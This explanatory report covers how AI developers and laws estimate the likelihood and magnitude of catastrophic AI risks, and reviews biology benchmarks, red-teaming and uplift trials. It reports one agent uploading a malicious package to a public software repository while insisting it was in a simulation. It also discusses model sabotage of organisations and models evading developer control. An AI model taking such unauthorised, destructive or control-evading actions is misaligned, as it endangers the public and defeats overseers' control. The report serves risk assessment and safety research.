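# Estimating the Likelihood and Magnitude of Catastrophic AI Risks: Methods and Their Reliability

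## What likelihood and magnitude mean in an AI risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to contribute to a stated harm and how bad that harm would be. AI developers now publish such estimates for catastrophes, mostly chemical or biological attacks, large cyberattacks, and harm from AI agents. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction.

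Published estimates of AI risk usually give a verbal rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's Claude models "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here meant a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't interpret these ratings without knowing which harm each one covers, over what period, and compared with what.

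### Likelihood, magnitude and expected harm

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage, which they wrote as

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage. Likelihood is p, the probability that a stated harm occurs in a stated period. The period matters a good deal: a 1% chance each year comes to about 63% over a century. Magnitude is x, the size of the harm if it occurs, in deaths, money or some other stated unit. Expected harm is the sum of p times x over all the outcomes.

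A hazard with a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing 1,000 people and a hazard with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, but a government would be unwise to treat them alike. The smaller disaster would strike about ten times in a century, so officials could see which precautions worked and budget for the next one. The larger would have about a 1% chance of striking in that time. It would almost certainly not occur that century whether the true odds were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year, and no hospital system could cope with it if it did. The government would therefore have to spend money on prevention before it had any evidence that prevention was needed. The catastrophes in AI risk estimates are of this larger, rarer type.

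Kaplan and Garrick represented a risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Two very different curves can have the same expected harm, or average damage, so they called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence".

The average is still useful for ranking risks. Anthropic used it in the February report to estimate the relative harm of sabotage, which may kill nobody directly. Suppose a later global catastrophe has probability p and size M, so its expected harm is pM. Sabotage that raises the probability by half, to 1.5p, adds 0.5pM. Anthropic therefore treated the expected harm from such sabotage as about half that of the catastrophe. This comparison doesn't require values for p or M, so it doesn't show how large either risk is.

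Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for counts and "probability" for a degree of belief. An event that has never happened has no past cases to count, so its probability has to be the second kind of number. On their scale, giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. That confidence depends on what a person knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles thought it was safe to reach into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. A developer with unpublished test results and an outsider without them can therefore assign different probabilities to the same catastrophe, and both can be reasoning correctly.

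### Capability and risk

A capability is something a model can do, while a risk concerns what is likely to happen. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished hazard from risk in a similar way. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

Much published work on AI stops at the hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review mostly by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, found that public attempts at estimation largely measure what models can do. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk estimate. The score says nothing about who would want to misuse the model or how well defended their targets are. One framework they reviewed, by Wisakanto and colleagues, separates the parts:

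P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If tests prove that a model has the capability, the first factor becomes 1, but the other two remain as uncertain as before.

### Baseline, marginal, absolute and residual risk

The baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system, since people could make weapons and break into computers before AI could help them. Developers do not all use the same baseline. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that OpenAI's threshold for dangerous help with biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's refers to a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives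 the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline affects a model's estimated uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A new model's uplift may look smaller against Anthropic's baseline than against Google DeepMind's, because the models of 2023 already gave some of the same help.

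Anthropic also reports marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose, with invented figures, that some kind of attack has a yearly probability of 10 in 10,000 without AI, and 20 in 10,000 once people can use the models already on the market. If another developer then releases a similar model and the probability rises to 21 in 10,000, that developer's marginal risk is 1 in 10,000. If every developer had that developer's models and safeguards, AI might still add about 10 in 10,000, which is the absolute risk. When many companies offer similar models, each could truthfully report a small marginal risk even if AI as a whole had doubled the probability of an attack.

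Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited. Normally, the chief executive and one other officer approve the risk report. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report instead.

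Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are counted, so it can differ between releases with the same capability. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's release document. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. An estimate of residual risk therefore has to treat them separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "absolute risk" for what remains after mitigations, so an absolute rating from Anthropic is already a residual one.

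### Words, bands and numbers

Estimates come in three forms. A qualitative estimate uses descriptive words, as in Anthropic's "very low but not negligible".

A semi-quantitative estimate attaches numbers to categories, and the usual example is the British government's register of national emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page for an earlier edition lists five grades of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. Each percentage is the chance that a reasonable worst case occurs at least once in the assessment period. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a future pandemic has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% (grade 4). The bands make different kinds of risk easy to compare, but they are coarse at the bottom of the scale. The lowest grade includes both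 a 1-in-600 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance, which is a very large difference when the outcome is a catastrophe.

A quantitative estimate gives figures for both likelihood and magnitude. Kaplan and Garrick reproduced one from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by rail. For a single 1,000-mile shipment, the probability that an accident would expose at least one person to the lowest dose listed was about 12 in a million. The probability that 1,000 or more people would receive a million times that dose was about 4 in a billion. AI has no comparable history of accidents, so more of the figures have to come from judgement.

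Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may use any of the three forms, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. People disagree about whether numbers or words work better. A good estimate in any form also shows how sure its makers are, for example with a credible interval, a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a six-level scale for expressing this uncertainty. It starts with naming the hazard, moves through worst cases, upper bounds and single best estimates, and ends with a family of risk curves whose spread shows how far the experts or data disagree. A rating of "low" with no further detail ranks below a single best estimate on this scale.

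### Building scenarios and estimating them

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A well-made scenario includes the starting event, the conditions required for it, the sequence of events that follows, the points where a defence might hold or fail, and the final harm.

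One of their illustrations is an event tree, a diagram that branches forward from a single event. In this one, a company releases a model that can produce very convincing phishing messages, without adequate safeguards. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, then on whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

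The estimator then needs a probability at each branch, and can easily go wrong by treating the steps as independent. If three steps each have a 10% chance of success, multiplying them gives 0.1%. But attackers skilled enough to manage the first step are probably better than average at the others. If success at each step raises the chance of the next to 50%, the result is 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. It also tends to build scenarios and estimate quantities separately, so researchers often quantify what they can measure instead of what matters most in the scenario.

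No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category for everything not yet thought of and giving it a probability. Their starting evidence was that nothing in that category had happened so far. Such a record is weaker evidence for AI than for reactors, because AI models change every few months.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five use deterministic tests as well as probabilities. A system must pass these tests however unlikely the failure in question. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability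 must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. This disagreement has little practical effect for now. Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can give such a proof for AI systems whose behaviour is learned in training rather than designed, so regulators and the public have to rely on estimates.

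### Agentic misuse and autonomous harm

AI agents can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. One is agentic misuse, in which people use agents to do harmful work, especially cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of abuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to assess how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm attackers did.

Autonomous harm is damage an agent causes through actions that no user asked for. Anthropic has described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers altered the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions.

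An estimate of misuse depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much the agent helps them. An estimate of autonomous harm, which involves no attackers, depends instead on how often a model would act harmfully, what access it has, and whether anyone would notice in time.

The definition of the second category has also changed. Anthropic's February description of sabotage included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes settings. In an April 2026 update on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic excluded both "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The two ratings cover slightly different harms, so they are not exactly comparable.

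### Where developers publish their estimates

Three kinds of document matter here.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears | What it contains on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A company's rules for severe risks | Revised from time to time | Capability thresholds and the safeguards they call for |
| System card | One model, or a few released together | With the release | Test results on capabilities and behaviour |
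| Risk report | A company's models and safeguards together | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Test results, safeguards and an overall rating for each threat model |

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to harm, specifying who or what acts, what the AI contributes, and what results.

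Risk reports are the newest of the three. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run from October 2025, judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that risk reports share much of their content with system cards but add an assessment of overall and marginal risk and the company's reasons for continuing. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only the misalignment threat model in the 186-page August 2026 report has a formal structure. The report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons more loosely.

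### The steps of an estimate

An estimator has to complete a series of steps to get from a model to a rating, and an error in any step carries through to the rating.

1. Choose a harm, state its size, and describe the route by which AI could lead to it.
2. Test what the model contributes along that route, against a stated baseline.
3. Turn the test results into a probability over a stated period. For misuse this takes assumptions about how many people would try and how often they would succeed. For autonomous harm it takes assumptions about how models behave and what access they have.
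4. Use forecasts from experts where there are no records to go on.
5. Reduce the figure to allow for safeguards, and allow for the chance that the safeguards fail.
6. State the likelihood and magnitude that result, as a number, a band or a word, and say how uncertain they are.

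## How developers choose and size the catastrophes they assess

No developer can assess every harm its models might cause, so each company picks a few. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered four threat models: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research and development. Automated research and development means AI that does the work of large scientific teams, fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries or to put dangerous technology in the hands of the AI itself. Anthropic argued that studying a few risks closely would produce better safeguards than covering many thinly. Its other research deals with problems such as child safety, political bias and self-harm.

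### Criteria for choosing a threat

Anthropic gave four criteria for deciding which threats come first:

1. The potential damage is high, and so is its likelihood.
2. AI has a clear role in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create.
3. The scenario survives a comparison with history. Attacks that have been rare or not very damaging get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
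4. Some additional factors favour it, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get.

The first criterion is close to expected harm. Anthropic said it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and sometimes reasons informally, but its entries for the four threat models include no such figures.

The historical check is weaker than it looks. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic acknowledged that these attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties. The threat would rank low on that record alone, but Anthropic keeps it on the list because AI might supply knowledge and skills that earlier attackers lacked. Automated R&D has no historical record to check. The choice of threats therefore depends heavily on how readily the company accepts that AI will change the pattern, and outsiders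 can't easily verify this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. The harm must have a plausible cause, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the outcome must be severe. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way with the tools available around 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement because they meet all five criteria. It puts areas that fall short on a separate research list.

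Anthropic's list has no measurability requirement. Such a requirement is sensible for a company that wants test results to trigger safeguards, but it can keep a serious harm off the main list because nobody has a good test for it. Anthropic kept novel weapons on its list while admitting that the threat is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations".

### Covid-19 as a yardstick

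For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic did not estimate how many people an AI-assisted attack would kill. Under "potential magnitude" it pointed to the damage that diseases have already done, and cited several estimates for Covid-19:

- A United Nations forecast from mid-2020 put the loss of world output at nearly $8.5 trillion over 2020 and 2021.
- The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October 2020 that losses would grow from $11 trillion over 2020–21 to $28 trillion over 2020–25.
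- A 2023 paper by Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used a later IMF figure of $13.8 trillion by 2024. It also gave 7–13 million excess deaths, and $10–17 trillion in lost future productivity and earnings from disrupted schooling.
- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the total harm to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, with a range of $10–22 trillion.

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate counts. The American total is larger than the UN's figure for the whole world because it includes a money value for deaths and ill health. Forecasting error also adds to the spread. The IMF's 2020 forecast was about twice its later figure, although the forecast covered one more year.

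Covid-19 proves that a pathogen can do harm on this scale, but not how likely an attack would be to do so. An attack might fail completely or kill dozens of people, and Anthropic gave no probabilities for the outcomes between a failed attack and a pandemic. A pandemic is one point near the far end of the risk curve, and Kaplan and Garrick would have wanted the whole curve.

Anthropic argued that the consequences are large enough to make the expected harm substantial even if few people attempt an attack. For example, a hypothetical rise of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly probability of an attack would add 1,000 expected deaths a year if the attack would kill 10 million people, but only one per century if it would kill 100. The argument therefore depends on having a reason to expect the larger outcome. Anthropic said only that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially raise the likelihood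 of such attacks, and that the methods of assessment remain very uncertain.

### Chemical, nuclear and novel weapons

Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones because it judged that attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. OpenAI also prioritizes biology and uses its biological test results to indicate chemical capability. A model that is unusually strong in chemistry but weaker in biology could therefore be rated too low.

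Anthropic used to group chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones. In February it set radiological and nuclear weapons aside, arguing that knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more, while the main obstacle to the other two is access to materials. The company still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, also cites physical barriers such as access to fissile material. It adds that OpenAI cannot fully study the threat outside a classified setting because much of the necessary information is classified. Only the physical barriers are a reason to think that AI adds little to the risk, since secrecy just makes the risk hard to measure.

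For novel weapons, Anthropic had in mind damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Its likelihood entry describes a chain of events in which a well-resourced programme tries to design such a weapon in violation of international agreements, succeeds, and the weapon is then released, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely, and gave no numerical probabilities.

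### Automated R&D and sabotage

Anthropic wrote that the value at stake in automated R&D could be "a multiple" of that in any other threat model in its report. It was most concerned about major and lasting changes in the global balance of power. The company had no consensus on a specific likelihood, but called such effects at least plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields.

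The magnitude of sabotage depends on the magnitude of automated R&D. Anthropic prioritised forms of sabotage that could raise the probability of the kind of global catastrophe in its automated R&D threat model by at least 50%, which is the source of its figure of about half the expected harm. The absolute increase depends on the starting probability, since a 50% rise could be from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 20% to 30%.

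The figure of one half also assumes that the sabotage takes place, so a developer estimating the current risk must multiply it by the chance that it does. Anthropic wrote that sabotage on this scale would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, but that it would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them.

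### Definitions in company frameworks and laws

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On the same day it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harms starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI notes there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

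Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main thresholds for misuse at "additional expected harm at severe scale". The April 2026 version added a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". The glossary doesn't define "severe" or "significant", so an outsider can't tell which tier would cover an attack that killed 500 people.

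California's SB 53 has a precise definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

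- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

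| Document | Version or status | Size of harm | Cyberattack | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, risk report | February 2026 | Most severe harms; no figure | No separate threat model | Set aside |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Version 2, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracked | Research list only |
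| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | Included | Included, but biology has priority |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Version 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe"; no figure | Included | Included |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | Only without meaningful human oversight | Included |
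| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Included |

The legal figures were negotiated. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and New York's original bill, as posted on the State Senate's website, set it at 100 or more. OpenAI's two thresholds are much higher than the legal figures. "Thousands" of people is at least 40 times as many as 50, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times $1 billion.

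### One event under several definitions

If an attacker used expert-level advice from a model to make a chemical weapon and killed 60 people with it, California's law would count the attack as a catastrophe, provided the advice contributed materially. The same attack would fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it, and of the plain meaning of Anthropic's wording.

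If a criminal gang steered an AI agent through a cyberattack that did $3 billion of damage to property, the damage would be large enough for SB 53, but the gang's supervision would probably keep the attack outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The same attack would count if the agent carried it out with nobody overseeing it.

The single-incident rule matters most for cybercrime, because its damage is spread across a very large number of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the total by half, the extra $250 billion a year could reach OpenAI's range for severe harm, even if no single attack crossed California's threshold. The estimate also includes spending on defence, so it is not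 directly comparable with California's threshold for property damage. New York's law also excludes falls in the value of shares.

Companies also disagree about whether cyberattacks belong on the list. Anterola and colleagues found that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left its cyber threshold undecided and that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities, but its policy does not require safeguards in response to the results. A possible reason is the company's view, stated in its February report, that robust defences are harder to build against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks. The report does cover cyber risk indirectly, because a model could commit sabotage by inserting security flaws into code.

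OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include cyberattack, but OpenAI bases its threshold on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the additional harm expected to result. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross the first threshold without crossing the second, for example if defenders adapted quickly. They tried to convert such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm, and produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattack, but they concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support a figure.

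### The share of harm attributable to AI

Even when the size of a disaster is clear, AI may be responsible for only part of it. Anthropic treated AI's share of responsibility as a separate question and left it open. It said the answer would depend on how much AI helped or sped up the attacker and what the attacker would have done without AI. It said only that AI's role could be significant in some circumstances.

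One way to measure the share is to compare expected harm with and without AI. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

additional harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

AI can increase the expected harm from attacks by making them more frequent, more likely to succeed or more damaging. For example, if attackers would succeed 2% of the time without a model and 6% of the time with it, and the damage per success stayed the same, the model would account for two-thirds of the expected harm. This share is an average over many possible attacks. After a single real attack, investigators can't observe what would have happened without the model.

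The test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is instead whether a model "materially" contributed, but neither law defines "materially". Both exclude risks from information that was already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

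Google DeepMind states in its framework that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk from releasing its own model is likely to be low. Two companies with similar models could therefore each report a small marginal risk, while under California's definition the full size of the harm would count for both. Under New York's law, a large developer may still argue after an incident that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

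### Past disasters as a guide to the worst outcomes

Historical data are most useful for harms that happen often, but even then they can mislead. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That is about a thirtieth of the global estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, and they treat it as a lower bound.

Pandemics are much rarer, and the largest cause most of the damage, so an estimate depends on whether the period studied includes one. Covid-19's 7–13 million excess deaths were between 0.1% and 0.2% of the world's population. Anthropic cited estimates that the 1918 influenza killed about 2% of the world's population and the Black Death about 30% of Europe's. An analyst who took Covid-19 as the worst case would underestimate the share of people killed by the 1918 influenza, just over a century ago, by a factor of more than ten.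 The historical record also can't include any disaster that left no survivors to record it.

Older disasters can also lead to overestimates. Medieval Europe had no vaccines or antibiotics, so a disease that spread there would probably kill a much smaller share of people today.

Deliberate attacks are also hard to size from past death tolls, which are low partly because the weapons are hard to make. AI could make them easier to make. An attacker could also design a weapon to be more damaging than anything in nature, which is why Anthropic treats novel weapons separately. OpenAI reserves its highest capability thresholds, "Critical", for new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent", and accepts that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Automated R&D, the threat with the largest potential magnitude in Anthropic's report, has no past disaster to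 compare it with.

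## What tests and controlled trials show about biological and chemical misuse

A developer worried about chemical and biological (CB) weapons needs to know how much its model would help someone make one. Testing this directly would be a crime, so developers and outside researchers use substitutes. Written biology exams have the weakest link to real harm. Computer-based tasks for AI agents and attempts by specialists to draw dangerous help out of a model have a closer link. Controlled trials in which people write attack plans are closer still, and trials in which people do laboratory work with safe materials are the closest. The more realistic methods are slow and expensive, and the only large laboratory trial so far tested models from mid-2025.

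### Knowledge benchmarks

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) on troubleshooting laboratory problems. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in the experts' own specialties. Anthropic's Claude models went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

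The expert score that models are compared with is a less demanding standard than the word "expert" suggests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. The experts averaged 22%, partly because an answer had to pick out every true statement in a list.

Low scores on biology tests used to be good evidence of safety, since a model that scored below virologists was unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the work. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on the large laboratory trial, argues that companies can no longer use most benchmarks in this way (METR, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice tests of biological risk in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores on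 most of them. Researchers call such tests saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish a new model from the previous one. A high score also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because these tests don't involve any laboratory work.

Newer benchmarks are more practical. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which a model predicts 21 experimental results supplied by seven academics. The results were not yet public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan a common laboratory procedure, but acknowledges that it doesn't measure whether models improve results in the laboratory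 and that agreement between graders doesn't make the grades scientifically valid.

All these benchmarks test the model alone. Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models, and others had only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The reported improvement is 4.16-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

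Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. They often did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they didn't use the models as well as they could have. On one long virology task, AI users did no better than the control group (53% against 58%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the AI group's advantage. If so, part of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source quickly. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so those results come from a few people answering many questions.

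### Agentic proxy tasks

Laboratory science also involves choosing software, analysing data and designing experiments. Evaluators test these skills with proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on seven models. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a program that could perform a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. The agents could often run the two specialised programs that RAND chose, but most did so inconsistently, and their success depended on which protein they were working with. This result gives some reason to doubt that a model's performance on a safe task predicts its performance on a dangerous one, which evaluators have to assume.

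Refusals also complicate the scores. The leading commercial models often declined RAND's riskier questions, or a content filter stopped them from answering. A refusal is evidence about the safeguard, but it is little evidence of what the model could do without it. Anthropic therefore gives trusted testers versions of its models with the safeguards removed.

AI agents have improved quickly on biology tasks. In May 2025 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 as "unable to consistently execute" short tasks in computational biology, according to The Stack, a technology news site. By September 2026 a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reported that agents had beaten the median human expert at several tasks, including the design of DNA fragments and laboratory automation. The tasks differed, so the two results give only a rough idea of the pace.

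Simulated laboratories are the most ambitious proxies. The company Sequitur Research asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out a simulated project on three harmless organisms. According to Turner, the aim was to measure how much of the work the model could do on its own. Samples get contaminated and equipment breaks in a real laboratory, but a simulation contains only the mishaps its programmers thought to include.

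### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. They can ask follow-up questions and notice problems that test designers did not anticipate. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Claude Opus 4 posed "substantially increased risk" in some steps toward a biological weapon. According to The Stack, Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

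Both findings can be true, but they are hard to combine into an estimate. Red-teaming usually has no control group, so nobody knows how far the specialists would have got with only a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming is good for discovering that a dangerous capability exists but cannot establish whether a model helps non-experts in general.

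Red-teaming by experts may overstate the help that a novice would get, because an experienced virologist can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, while a novice may follow bad advice for weeks. It could still be a fair guide to the help a trained scientist would get, which matters because trained scientists have less to learn before they become dangerous.

### Planning trials and Anthropic's 2025 result

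Controlled trials compare the work of a group given an AI model with that of a group restricted to the internet. The early trials found that AI made little difference. RAND divided 15 teams between the two conditions, using models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable the teams' plans for a biological attack were. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 100 participants, found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

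Anthropic obtained a much larger effect in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. There were 8–10 people in each group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Anthropic reported the results in the system card for the Claude 4 models:

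| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set its limit for acceptable uplift at 2.8 times and judged the Opus 4 result "sufficiently close" to that limit to matter, according to *Primers • Claude 4*, a technical summary of the card. Every plan still contained critical failures, mistakes that would have stopped it from working, but Anthropic said the groups with Claude had substantially fewer.

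This result could not settle whether Opus 4 was dangerous, partly because the groups were small. The limit was 2.8 times the control group's average, or a score of 70%, which was well within the margin of error on the Opus 4 average. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been over the limit.

The scores are also hard to interpret. One critical failure can ruin an otherwise good plan, so a plan that earns 63% of the marks does not have a 63% chance of success, and a ratio of scores isn't a ratio of probabilities. Anthropic itself called such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

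Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background. This was a reasonable response to an ambiguous result, but it was not a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.
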